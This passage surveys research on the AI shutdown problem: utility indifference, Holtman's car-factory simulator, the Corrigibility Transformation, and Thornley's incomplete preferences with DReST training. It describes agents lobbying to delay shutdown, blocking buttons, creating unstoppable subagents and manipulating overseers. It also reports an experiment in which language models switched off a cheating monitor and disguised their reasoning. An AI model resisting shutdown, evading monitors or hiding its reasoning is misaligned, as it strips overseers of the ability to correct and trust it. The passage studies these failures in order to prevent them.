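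In a brief remark, Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the construction failure but still makes agents act on what amount to incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. His version compares different cases, because its random event can, very rarely, block the signal even after a press. An Alignment Forum post, *indifference utility functions*, writes the compensation for a change from one utility function, u, to another, v, as

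C = E(u | press, change fails) − E(v | press, change succeeds).

The bonus is the utility the agent would have expected if someone had pressed the button but the change had failed, whereas the 2015 formula uses the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

With this bonus, the agent gains nothing by using the mechanical arm. After tails the arm presses the button, and if the change then fails, the coin still shows tails and u is still 0. So the agent counts 0 for tails and 10 for heads, an average of 5, the same as if it had only watched. The bonus also leads the agent to value the risky plan that the programmers would interrupt at about −88, so it rejects that plan.

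But this agent acts as if the change to its goal will always fail, so it accepts bets that lose heavily whenever the signal gets through. By the time it loses, its goal has changed, and the compensation gives it as much utility as if it had won.

It is harder to see how Armstrong's version avoids the construction failure. His paper *Motivated Value Selection* shows that an agent about to change from u to v is indifferent between actions that affect only v. It also says that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, which is Theorem 6 in words. In a footnote, Armstrong lists subagents without the value-changing component among the problems that Soares and his co-authors raise, and suggests that a small tweak may resolve them. The published version does not support the remark by Soares and his co-authors, but they cited the paper before it appeared and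 may have had a different draft in mind.

### When a trivial gain decides

A cruder form of indifference compensates the agent only once it has reached the point where people can shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this form in a series of small games. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models an AI that tries to maximise a human's payoff while still learning what the human wants. In Carey's games, there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the AI's reward function. The AI knows that it will obey any shutdown order it receives in a "button state", but it can take a detour around that state.

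Utility indifference gives the AI, if it shuts down, the utility it would have expected from continuing to run from the state where the button can be pressed. Once in that state, the AI has no reason to resist a shutdown order. Whether it takes a route through that state depends on how much utility it would lose or gain from the detour.

In one game, the detour lowers the AI's payoff by a trivial amount, so even a faulty AI avoids it, goes to the button state and shuts down on command. A simple strategy then gives the human 1 if the AI works properly and 0 if it does not, or 0.9 on average. In the other game, the detour raises the AI's payoff by a trivial amount, so the AI takes it. In 5% of all plays, the AI has the faulty reward function and the human has the preferences for which the error does harm. The human then loses 50, which lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Since the human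 can never gain more than 2 in the remaining plays, no strategy yields a positive average.

A trivial gain is quite plausible, because the AI might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources. Carey adds that the detour can also represent an AI removing the parts it would use to shut down. On that reading, the game reproduces the failure to pass shutdown behaviour on to later systems. Calculating the compensation from the first action onwards, as f does, doesn't prevent this either, because the resulting agent also blocks its button if blocking raises the unpressed value even slightly.

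Designers could raise the reward for shutting down until it equals whatever the AI could get by avoiding shutdown altogether. If they keep the two exactly equal at all times, the AI has no preference between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, and its choice is often undefined. Carey considers having the AI obey the human whenever it is indifferent. But the reward makes it indifferent in every button state, so it would always follow orders, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy. He leaves the problem unresolved.

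A slight bias in the agent's utility would break the ties. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest one for a different purpose, to give an agent a reason to keep its correction. Such a bias could make the agent favour the button, but only when the competing gains are smaller than the bias. A larger bias can outweigh larger gains, but it also gives the agent more of the stake in the button that exact indifference was supposed to remove.

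### What counts as shutting down

Everything so far assumes that U_S describes a safe shutdown. This is fairly easy to describe for a program that runs on a single computer and has had little contact with the outside world. The program saves its state to disk and turns off the power. Safe shutdown is harder to describe for larger systems, as with the half-finished building that an agent can neither abandon at once nor take down quickly. Carey and Everitt add the examples of a system that runs an electricity network, where a sudden switch-off could be dangerous, and one that has handed its work to other agents, where a switch-off might achieve nothing. They write that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user.

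That description works for a person, but an agent needs a utility function. Soares and colleagues warn that if U_S rewards the agent for disposing of dangerous materials before it stops, the agent may satisfy the wording in a way nobody intended. The right behaviour also varies with the situation, so Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances and speaks of shutdown requests in general rather than of one button.

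Mistakes in U_S are serious because, when the rest of the method works, the agent acts purely on U_S after a press. The button protects people from errors in U_N, but the model contains no second button to protect them from errors in U_S. The agent also makes no preparations for a press, so it may be halfway through a job that is very hard to stop safely when the press comes. Those are the situations where the programmers are most likely to have got U_S wrong. Better compensation would not help them specify U_S correctly, and any design with a shutdown button has to specify what the agent should do after a press.

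The button may also stop working, and an indifferent agent gains nothing by repairing it or reporting the fault. Carey and Everitt note that the agent also has no incentive to preserve equipment it uses only during shutdown, or to make sure that people give it the right instruction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* likewise includes honesty among the things that indifference fails to secure.

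Carey and Everitt show how the second gap can harm people. In their example, a human is equally likely to want the system to shut down or to continue. Without manipulation, the human asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. If the system manipulates them, they may fail to ask. Manipulation also slightly raises the system's reward, so an indifferent system manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's expected utility is −0.25, and shutting down would have been at least as good. The system manipulates the human for the small reward, not to avoid shutdown, and it ignores the effect on the instruction, as an indifferent agent should.

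The requirements can also conflict with honest warnings. An agent that discovers a dangerous fault in itself ought to tell someone, who will probably then press the button. If it speaks up so that people will stop it, it is trying to cause a press, which the third requirement forbids it any incentive to do. That requirement is meant to prevent an agent from misbehaving to get itself shut down, but its wording also covers an honest warning. Thorstad avoids the conflict by dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests, but his version then needs another safeguard against an agent that does damage in order to be switched off.

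## Repairs that keep the utility function

In a 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues suggested that an agent would stop managing the news if it considered what would happen with the button unpressed. Readers soon turned the suggestion into formulas, and later designs build on the same idea.

### Preventing the press in imagination

"Given that nobody pressed the button" and "if something had prevented the press" describe different situations. One example is the agent that builds a mechanical arm to press its button when a coin lands tails. Given that nobody pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, but jamming the arm would not have changed how the coin landed. The second phrase describes an intervention, which changes one thing and leaves alone everything that does not depend on it.

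Swapping one phrase for the other inside f is not quite enough. Suppose that after a press the agent receives the normal utility it would have expected before the toss if the press were prevented. That expected utility is 5. With the arm in place, the agent gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it still prefers the arm to watching, which is worth 5.

The correction has to look at each case separately, with the coin as it actually fell:

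f(a1, o) = (best U_N in the same case with the press prevented) − (best U_S in the same case).

Here o covers everything the agent has observed, including the coin. After tails, the first part is 0, so the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. As with the original f, after a press the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest.

The causal version also corrects how the agent values the risky plan that fails nine times in ten and always provokes a button press when it fails. The agent now counts the damage in full and values the plan at −88 instead of 20. But f still subtracts U_S, so an agent choosing between machines without halting code (plan A) and machines with it (plan B) still picks plan A, which it values at 10, over plan B, which it values at 9.99.

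The designers also have to decide what changes in the imagined world. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 back if the button signal never arrives. If the intervention changes only the signal, the agent imagines collecting the 2 units, values the deal at +1, and accepts. In the real world the signal arrives, so the agent loses 1 unit every time. The agent would refuse if getting the 2 units depended on the programmers not pressing the button, because they still press it in the imagined world.

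One possible repair is to imagine that the signal arrives and the agent keeps working anyway. But somebody could then offer a payment for continuing to work, and the agent would pay for that offer too.

### A fixed chance of shutdown

To make the agent care about safe shutdown again, U_S needs a positive weight that the agent cannot influence. In one proposal the designers choose a number p, and the agent picks its first action as if a press had probability p, whatever the real chance is. The utility function becomes

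- (1 − p) × U_N + p × (best U_S available in the same case) if nobody pressed the button
- p × U_S + (1 − p) × (best U_N available in the same case) if somebody did.

The agent's second action affects only U_N in the first line and only U_S in the second, so the agent works normally without a press and shuts down after one. When it chooses its first action, both lines have the same value in any given case, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press.

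With p = 0.01, plan A is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−1000) = −0.10. Plan B is worth 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × 1, or about 9.90, so the agent includes the halting code. The causal change is in the words "in the same case". If the designers leave out this change and give fixed weights to the averages over unpressed and pressed cases, the agent still builds the arm. The table gives each plan's value with and without each repair, assuming U_S is 0 in the coin example.

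| Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original f | 10 | 9.99 | 5 | 10 |
| Causal change only | 10 | 9.99 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed p only | −0.10 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 9.90 |
| Both | −0.10 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The number p is more a weight than a forecast, because changing it has the same effect as rescaling U_S. Choosing p means deciding how much normal work a safe shutdown is worth. At p = 0.01, the agent leaves out the halting code if doing so gains more than about 10.1 units of U_N. An agent that had concluded it must build an army of machines to save the world might expect to gain far more than that, and people would badly need the halting code in that case. A larger p would protect them, but U_S would then dominate small everyday decisions, so U_S itself would have to assign much worse values to large failures than to small ones.

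A fixed p also ignores evidence. In the chemical plant example, the faster process is worth 10.1 and the slower one 10. If stopping the faster one halfway does 5 units of damage under U_S and the real chance of a press is 30%, the expected damage is 1.5 units, far more than the extra speed is worth. But with p fixed at 0.01, the agent counts only 0.05 units of damage and runs the faster process.

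### Interruptions during learning

These formulas assume an agent that already knows how its world works. An agent that learns by trial and error also learns from interruptions, so it can learn to avoid the people who interrupt it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). *Corrigibility Transformation* describes their approach as defining a corrigible policy, or rule for choosing actions, rather than a corrigible reward function. An agent following this policy pursues its original goal until it receives a signal to stop, and then it stops.

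A hypothetical delivery robot can take a short corridor, where a delivery is worth 10, or a longer route, where it is worth 7. Staff in the corridor stop the robot half the time and make it wait until the delivery is worthless. Sarsa includes forced actions in its value estimates, so it averages the successful and interrupted trips and values the corridor at 5. The robot therefore learns to take the longer route, away from the staff.

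Q-learning ignores forced actions, so its estimate for the corridor stays at 10 as long as the robot keeps trying every action often enough for the estimates to settle. Sarsa reaches the same estimate with a correction like the one Armstrong and O'Rourke describe.

This keeps interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but it doesn't stop the robot from planning to disable the switch. According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, the approach requires a description of the world that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Such a description leaves out plans like cutting the wire to the switch. If the description instead includes the switch as an object and shutdown as a consequence of standing in the wrong place, Q-learning counts the lost deliveries like any other loss, and the robot learns to press any button that prevents them.

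### A simulated car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, considers an agent that can plan around its switch and whose reward function is part of the world, so the agent, other people or an accident could change it. He developed his design with a simulator of a car factory. In each step the agent builds ten petrol cars, builds ten electric cars, or builds nine petrol cars and uses the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. Each petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 after it, while each electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth step.

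Without a correction, the agent lobbies for delay, and if its influence is strong enough, it delays the button press past the end of the 25-step run. Raising the agent's reward for electric cars after the press brings back the old dilemma. In one set of runs, it lobbies for delay when the reward is 1.5 per car, lobbies for an earlier press when it is 2.5, and stops lobbying when it is exactly 2.

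Holtman's correction term has the agent work out the right amount itself, at the moment of the press:

f = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the total future reward that an agent pursuing the normal goal would expect from the present state, and V_S is the equivalent for the shutdown goal. The new term extends the case-by-case causal correction to many steps. The coin has already landed when the button is pressed, so its result stays fixed. The correction also avoids dividing zero by zero, which the 2015 formula does frequently in this factory because the agent often knows for certain that a press is coming. With the new term, the agent builds petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, at every level of lobbying power in the comparison.

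The simulator also offers a gamble that either doubles a step's output or reduces it to zero. The gamble comes with an arm that presses the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 formula gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%. Holtman's agent judges the gamble by its odds alone and declines when they are below 50%. But when the odds are good, it accepts both the gamble and the arm, because the arm doesn't make it worse off. Holtman counts this as a breach of the requirement not to cause a button press.

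The same weakness appears whenever the button has a side benefit. If pressing or disabling it raises that step's production by 1%, the agent does so, and if it lowers production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone. Holtman proposes making interference harder. For example, a remote centre could keep sending signed permission messages, and the agent would treat their absence as a press. To keep working without permission, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This works only while such an attack takes more resources than the agent could gain from it.

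A second term penalizes the agent for being unprepared to shut down. Before the button is pressed, the agent loses 10,000 at each step where an agent with the shutdown goal could expect less than a set minimum utility. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that V_N describes, so it gives the agent no reason to hasten or delay the press. Holtman adds a matching sixth requirement to the original five, that the agent must maintain the sensors and equipment needed for a minimally successful shutdown.

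In one run, something will destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3. It gives up the car only when the penalty is in place. In another run, the agent can add a second assembly line under a subagent that obeys stop signals or, at the same cost, under one that ignores them. It has no preference without the penalty, but chooses the obedient subagent when the penalty is added. The penalty would also settle the choice between plans A and B, since −1000 is far below any sensible minimum. Above the minimum, however, the agent has no reason to prefer an excellent shutdown to one that is barely acceptable.

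The penalty also covers only what the shutdown goal measures. A subagent that builds petrol engines produces no finished cars, so nothing in the formula discourages the agent from making such a subagent unstoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to keep control of their subagents anyway, because they may want to reassign them later. He relies on this expectation to meet the fourth requirement.

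### What the proofs cover

Holtman formally proves the first and fifth requirements. Before a press, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues the normal goal with the penalty added, and afterwards exactly like one that pursues the shutdown goal. He also proves that, as long as a press is possible, the agent has an incentive to protect its shutdown goal from changes that would alter its behaviour. The proofs assume three things:

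1. The agent can always keep its reward function intact, and chooses to, whether it pursues the combined, normal or shutdown goal.
2. The value of each reward function does not depend on which reward function the agent carries.
3. The rest of the world does not react to which one it carries.

Holtman could not complete the proof without the third assumption, so he asked whether an agent could benefit by making it false, and found that one could. The agent builds a device that reads the agent's reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown goal there. The real agent never has the pure shutdown goal, only a combined function that includes it, so the device goes off only in the imagined future used to calculate V_S. This lowers V_S, and because f subtracts V_S, the agent's utility after a press rises. The agent then lobbies for an earlier press to get the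 gain sooner. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". His improved version calculates V_N and V_S in imagined futures where the agent still has the combined function, so the device has nothing to detect. This version needs only a version of the first assumption.

That assumption can fail in many ways, for example if a weasel chews through the agent's wiring. In the simulator, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor goes back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches just over 5,000 cars. But a very large penalty may lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against meteorites, or to give in to anyone who makes even a barely credible threat to alter its reward function.

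Holtman's abstract describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and this description drew objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, warned, without having read Holtman's paper, that its claims were very large and that he would be very surprised if it fulfilled them. Alex Turner, who had read about six pages, objected that the abstract seemed to promise safe behaviour from real machines, whereas the proofs concern a formal property in a known environment where the agent can identify a button press. Holtman replied that he claimed only the listed properties under the stated conditions, with some remaining risk, and that nobody could guarantee perfect safety.

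Neither critic pointed to an error in a proof, but the abstract's wording is stronger than the results justify. The requirements that the agent not prevent or cause a button press depend on making the button hard to tamper with, and the requirement about subagents depends on an expectation about how advanced agents will behave.

In the second version of his paper, Holtman adds that an agent can satisfy all six requirements and still lobby for other reasons. His later designs let people install a new reward function while the agent keeps running, so the designers need to specify in advance only that the agent accepts authorised updates quickly. They can describe any particular shutdown when the need arises. Holtman at first attributed the 2015 failure partly to a model in which nothing could alter the agent's utility function. He now attributes it to the use of a conditional probability where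 a causal counterfactual belonged.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* turns the imagined alternative into a real option. The method can start from almost any goal and builds a new one in four steps:

1. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update, including shutdown, that arrives through the designated channels. Refusing costs nothing.
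2. For each action, it predicts the total reward it would earn under the original goal if it took that action and refused.
3. It receives this predicted amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting.
4. It receives the payment after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and cares about no later reward.

Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target, passing a spot where it will probably receive a shutdown signal, or first take a detour to disable the signal. The straight route is worth 10 if the robot refuses to shut down and 1 if it accepts. The detour is worth 9 either way. With a bonus of 1, the values are as follows.

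| Route and response | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Straight, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 10 |

Because the robot can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to take the detour, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The robot therefore walks straight ahead and shuts down if the signal comes. Long-term planning still affects its choices through the prediction, but the robot has already received its reward, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal or by tampering with the reward afterward.

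The paper proves that, until someone requests an update, the new goal performs as well as the original, and that no other corrigible goal performs better by the original's standard. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself. For the performance results, an action must also have the same effects whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that an update fails. This condition is close to Holtman's third assumption. Blocking updates must also set back the agent's goal at least slightly, because the agent has no preference about ways of blocking them that don't.

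Because the prediction assumes refusal, a bad coin toss stays bad, and the agent gains nothing from the mechanical arm or from preparing for a shutdown. The paper relies on the original goal to ensure that shutdown does no harm, so an agent whose original goal ignores the half-full chemical tank will still run the faster process.

The transformation needs an extension to deter a corrigible agent from creating incorrigible ones. Before applying it, the designers penalize every action that creates an agent without the same property, by more than any possible difference in predicted reward. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, so that it predicts obedient ones will be no less useful than disobedient ones. This requires a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. *Corrigibility Transformation* does not fully define these actions, but suggests that for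 the near future the list could consist of those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

The August 2026 version reports three experiments. In the first, small neural networks learned to cross a grid to a target worth 32 points. Two tiles on the way each triggered a shutdown signal 90% of the time, only one of them through the designated channel. A button could disable each tile. Across 64 training runs with both tiles active, agents with the transformed goal accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of tests, close to the 90% limit set by the signal. Ordinary agents accepted it in 6%. Agents with no power to refuse pressed the button that disabled the designated signal in 62.5% of tests.

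Another group would earn 128 points for shutting down, four times the value of the target, but accepted in only 9% of tests. Accepting would have maximised their reward, so these agents had not learned to maximise it. All the agents had first practised on examples in which they refused shutdown, and the transformed goal gives its bonus at every step, not only when a signal arrives. The comparison therefore partly measures how quickly agents learn from each reward.

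In the second experiment, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them avoid unripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 98% of tests, agents offered a large reward for accepting it in 96%, and ordinary agents in 5%. Where fruit was scarce, acceptance fell to 95% with the transformed goal and 74% with the reward. Agents that could not refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit.

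The third experiment tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. The prompt told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models had the goal of passing the tests uncaught and could switch off the monitor, they switched it off in 73% of cases on average. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they switched it off in 1%. The estimated rate at which they disguised their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, although Kimi-K2.5 accounted for nearly all the disguised reasoning under the original goal.

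The new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions would leave the monitor on whether or not the transformation had changed its incentives. The drop in disguised reasoning is somewhat better evidence, since the prompt did not directly forbid such reasoning. Training a language model on the transformed reward would be a direct test, which the paper leaves to future work.

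## Replacing indifference with incomplete preferences

Given any two outcomes, an agent with a utility function either prefers one or values both exactly equally. Utility indifference and its repairs all keep this feature. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button, then raises the possibility of giving this feature up.

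### Six assumptions about the agent

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice changes the probability of a press, but not what happens after a press or without one. The agent compares prospects, which are sets of possible futures with a probability for each. The theorem rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
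2. The agent thinks at least one step ahead and judges its options by what it predicts will follow.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
4. If it values two prospects equally, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
5. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
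6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

An agent that meets all six assumptions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the prospect without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the prospect with one. The result depends mostly on the sixth assumption, because preventing a press moves probability from the pressed prospect to the unpressed one. The 2015 theorems of Soares and his co-authors covered only agents that maximise expected utility, whereas this theorem covers a wider class. Thorstad objects that the setting leaves out the shutdown request, from which an agent could learn that something is wrong.

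Thornley doubts that designers could reliably break the third assumption by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent trained not to block the button may still build a decoy, mislead the people in charge or get another agent to block it.

The dislike might also be too weak. Suppose a research agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't care whether it shuts down tonight or spends tomorrow discovering nothing. It will give up today's 50 facts if that prevents a shutdown tonight and lets it discover the 101. The third theorem generalises this example by showing that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

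### Telling a tie from a gap

The first theorem doesn't cover an agent that has no preference between the pressed and unpressed prospects. An agent can lack a preference in two ways, and we can distinguish them by adding a small bonus to one option, which philosophers call sweetening.

If someone values two banknotes exactly equally, adding a penny to one settles the choice. But someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't decide after the law firm adds a pound to the salary. This person doesn't rank the two careers at all, even as equals. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

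His second theorem shows how fragile ties are. It assumes that the agent's preferences have no gaps, are transitive, and don't depend on what other options are available. Any lack of preference must then be a tie, and any improvement to one side breaks it. Suppose the research agent can discover zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more facts when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. At most six of these pairs can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30, and each preference can give it a reason to interfere with the button.

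The correction term f seems to avoid this result. Suppose the case where the button isn't pressed is worth 10, so f raises the pressed case to 10. If the unpressed case improves to 11, f rises by 1 and the two cases remain tied. But f also rises if shutdown gets worse, which is why the agent on the construction project leaves out the halting code. The correction keeps the tie by compensating the agent for every change, including changes people would want it to care about.

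According to Thornley, the correction term breaks the first of the six assumptions. The same shutdown is worth 10 or 11 depending on what the agent would otherwise have had, so its rank against another outcome can change. The correction doesn't need to break the third assumption. In the setting of the first theorem, preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone all lead to the same two prospects, so f is the same for all three.

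### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's alternative uses gaps where the correction term uses ties. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions up to shutdown. The agent prefers five facts before an early shutdown to four, and five before a late shutdown to four, but has no preference between any early shutdown and any late one. No bonus to one side changes that. (*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps with an AI that is uncertain what people want.)

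Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. An agent with no preference about when it shuts down might therefore choose at random whether to resist shutdown. They reply that this happens only when each action leads to one certain trajectory, whereas in the wider world almost every action leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown. For such choices, they argue, a lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths, together with some further conditions, makes the agent neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values to shift probability from one length to another.

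Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give a stronger version, Neutrality+, which they attribute to a later proof by Thornley. Take two actions that leave the same finite set of trajectory lengths possible. For each action, work out the expected utility given each length, and add up the results:

Σ u(action | length), over all the possible lengths.

The agent chooses the action with the larger sum. An ordinary agent would first multiply each term by the probability of that length.

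Suppose an agent collects coins and can either leave its button alone or spend one coin's worth of effort on blocking it.

| Action | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected coins | Sum without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4 | 8 |
| Block | 1 | 5 | 10% | 4.6 | 6 |

The ordinary agent blocks the button because doing so raises its expected coins from 4 to 4.6. The neutral agent leaves the button alone because blocking would cost it a coin whether shutdown comes early or late, and it gives no weight to the extra chance of a late shutdown. Cullen and colleagues compare the neutral agent to someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment.

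Unlike an agent with the correction term, the neutral agent considers what happens after a button press. On the construction project, leaving out the halting code scores 10 − 1000 = −990, and including it scores 9.99 + 1 = 10.99. The neutral agent therefore includes the code, provided its utility for early shutdowns counts what the machines do afterwards.

The formula works much like the repair that gives the pressed case a fixed weight, and it can lead to the same problem with the mechanical arm. Suppose a coin lands heads one time in ten, heads is worth 10 and tails 0, and someone may press the button for unrelated reasons. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value is 1 whether shutdown comes early or late, for a sum of 2. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the expected value is 10 for late shutdown and 0 for early shutdown, for a sum of 10, so the agent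 builds the arm.

Neutrality also rules out manipulation only when the agent would have to give something up to do it. If the agent gives up nothing by blocking the button, it has no reason to avoid doing so, and if blocking yields an extra coin at every length, the agent blocks. Holtman's simulated agent had the same weakness when interfering with its button slightly raised production.

### A reward that favours variety

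Thornley and colleagues train such preferences with a reward function called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and earns less each time it repeats a trajectory length. It can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as possible within that length.

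For collecting a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected at the length it chose. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, the multiplier in the second round is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its first choice and 1.05 if it chooses the other length.

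Dividing by m, the most an agent can score in a game of a given length, removes the advantage of a longer game. If the best possible score is 2 in a short game and 3 in a long one, each counts as 1 before the multiplier. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises total expected reward over two or more rounds also gets the highest possible score on measures of both usefulness and neutrality.

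Usefulness is the expected share of coins the agent collects, out of those available at the length it chose. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of its choice of length, −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length). With two lengths, an agent that always picks the same one scores 0, an 80/20 split scores 0.72, and an even split scores 1.

Cullen and her co-authors describe these preferences as a backstop, because an agent that has learned the wrong goals might still let people shut it down. The backstop helps only if designers can train these preferences more reliably than good goals. Thornley expects that they can, because anyone can observe when a trajectory ends and reward it accurately, and because the condition is simple. Cullen and her co-authors plan to test this.

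### From gridworlds to language models

The 2024 experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main example, the game ends after four moves, or after eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in four moves and one worth 3 in eight. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and takes the best coin it can reach in either case. Thornley and colleagues trained agents on this board and eight others with a simple learning method that stores its choices in a table. The agents became both useful and neutral, and needed few more rounds of training than agents trained on an ordinary reward. But each agent learned a single board, so these experiments could not show whether the behaviour carries over to new ones.

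Cullen and colleagues tested that with neural networks. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents on 976 boards, then tested the agents on 200 others. The scores below are averages over five training runs.

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
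| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The researchers were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful. Ordinary agents did better on their training boards, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from overfitting.

They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times, and never chose a worse one. A version trained with an ordinary reward chose the best long option every time. In a further test, the models could gain a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The DReST model did so in 47% of cases, compared with 91% for the ordinary one. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model that had learned to answer at random would also score around 50%.

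A revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* includes a better test. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 500 prompts in which delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length, as with blocking in the coin example. Before DReST training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training lowered these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. Both final figures are well below one half, so random answering does not explain the result, but a perfectly neutral agent would score 0.

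Control prompts showed how well each model had learned neutrality. Qwen tended to influence shutdown when doing so raised the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so did not lower the score. Neutrality predicts both results, but neither is reassuring if the goal is an agent that leaves the shutdown button alone. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length. This may be safer, but it suggests that Llama learned something cruder than neutrality.

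### How much performance the agent loses

Thorstad argues that this training carries a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best at each length but ignores that it could choose a better length.

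Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short game or one worth 4 in a long game. An ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a neutral agent averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the long game's coin is worth 100, the averages are 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, because the coins in the longer game can be worth any amount. The usefulness scores in the experiments don't measure this loss, so they aren't evidence against the objection.

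Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They chose it because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer trajectories. They rely on Thornley's argument that an agent in the wider world can do good work while treating its chances of shutdown as given, and they leave testing this experimentally for later.

That reply deals with the coin-tossing, because Neutrality+ usually gives a definite choice when the time of shutdown is uncertain, but it leaves out cases where staying on is valuable. If a flat battery or a fall down the stairs counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot has no reason to spend effort avoiding either. Whether this loss of usefulness is justified depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without neutrality, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments have not established this.

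### Tiny probabilities, subagents and money pumps

*Corrigibility Transformation* also mentions a performance penalty, but its main objection concerns safety. Thornley's design treats a very small probability of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, because Neutrality+ leaves out the probability of each trajectory length, so any possible length counts in full.

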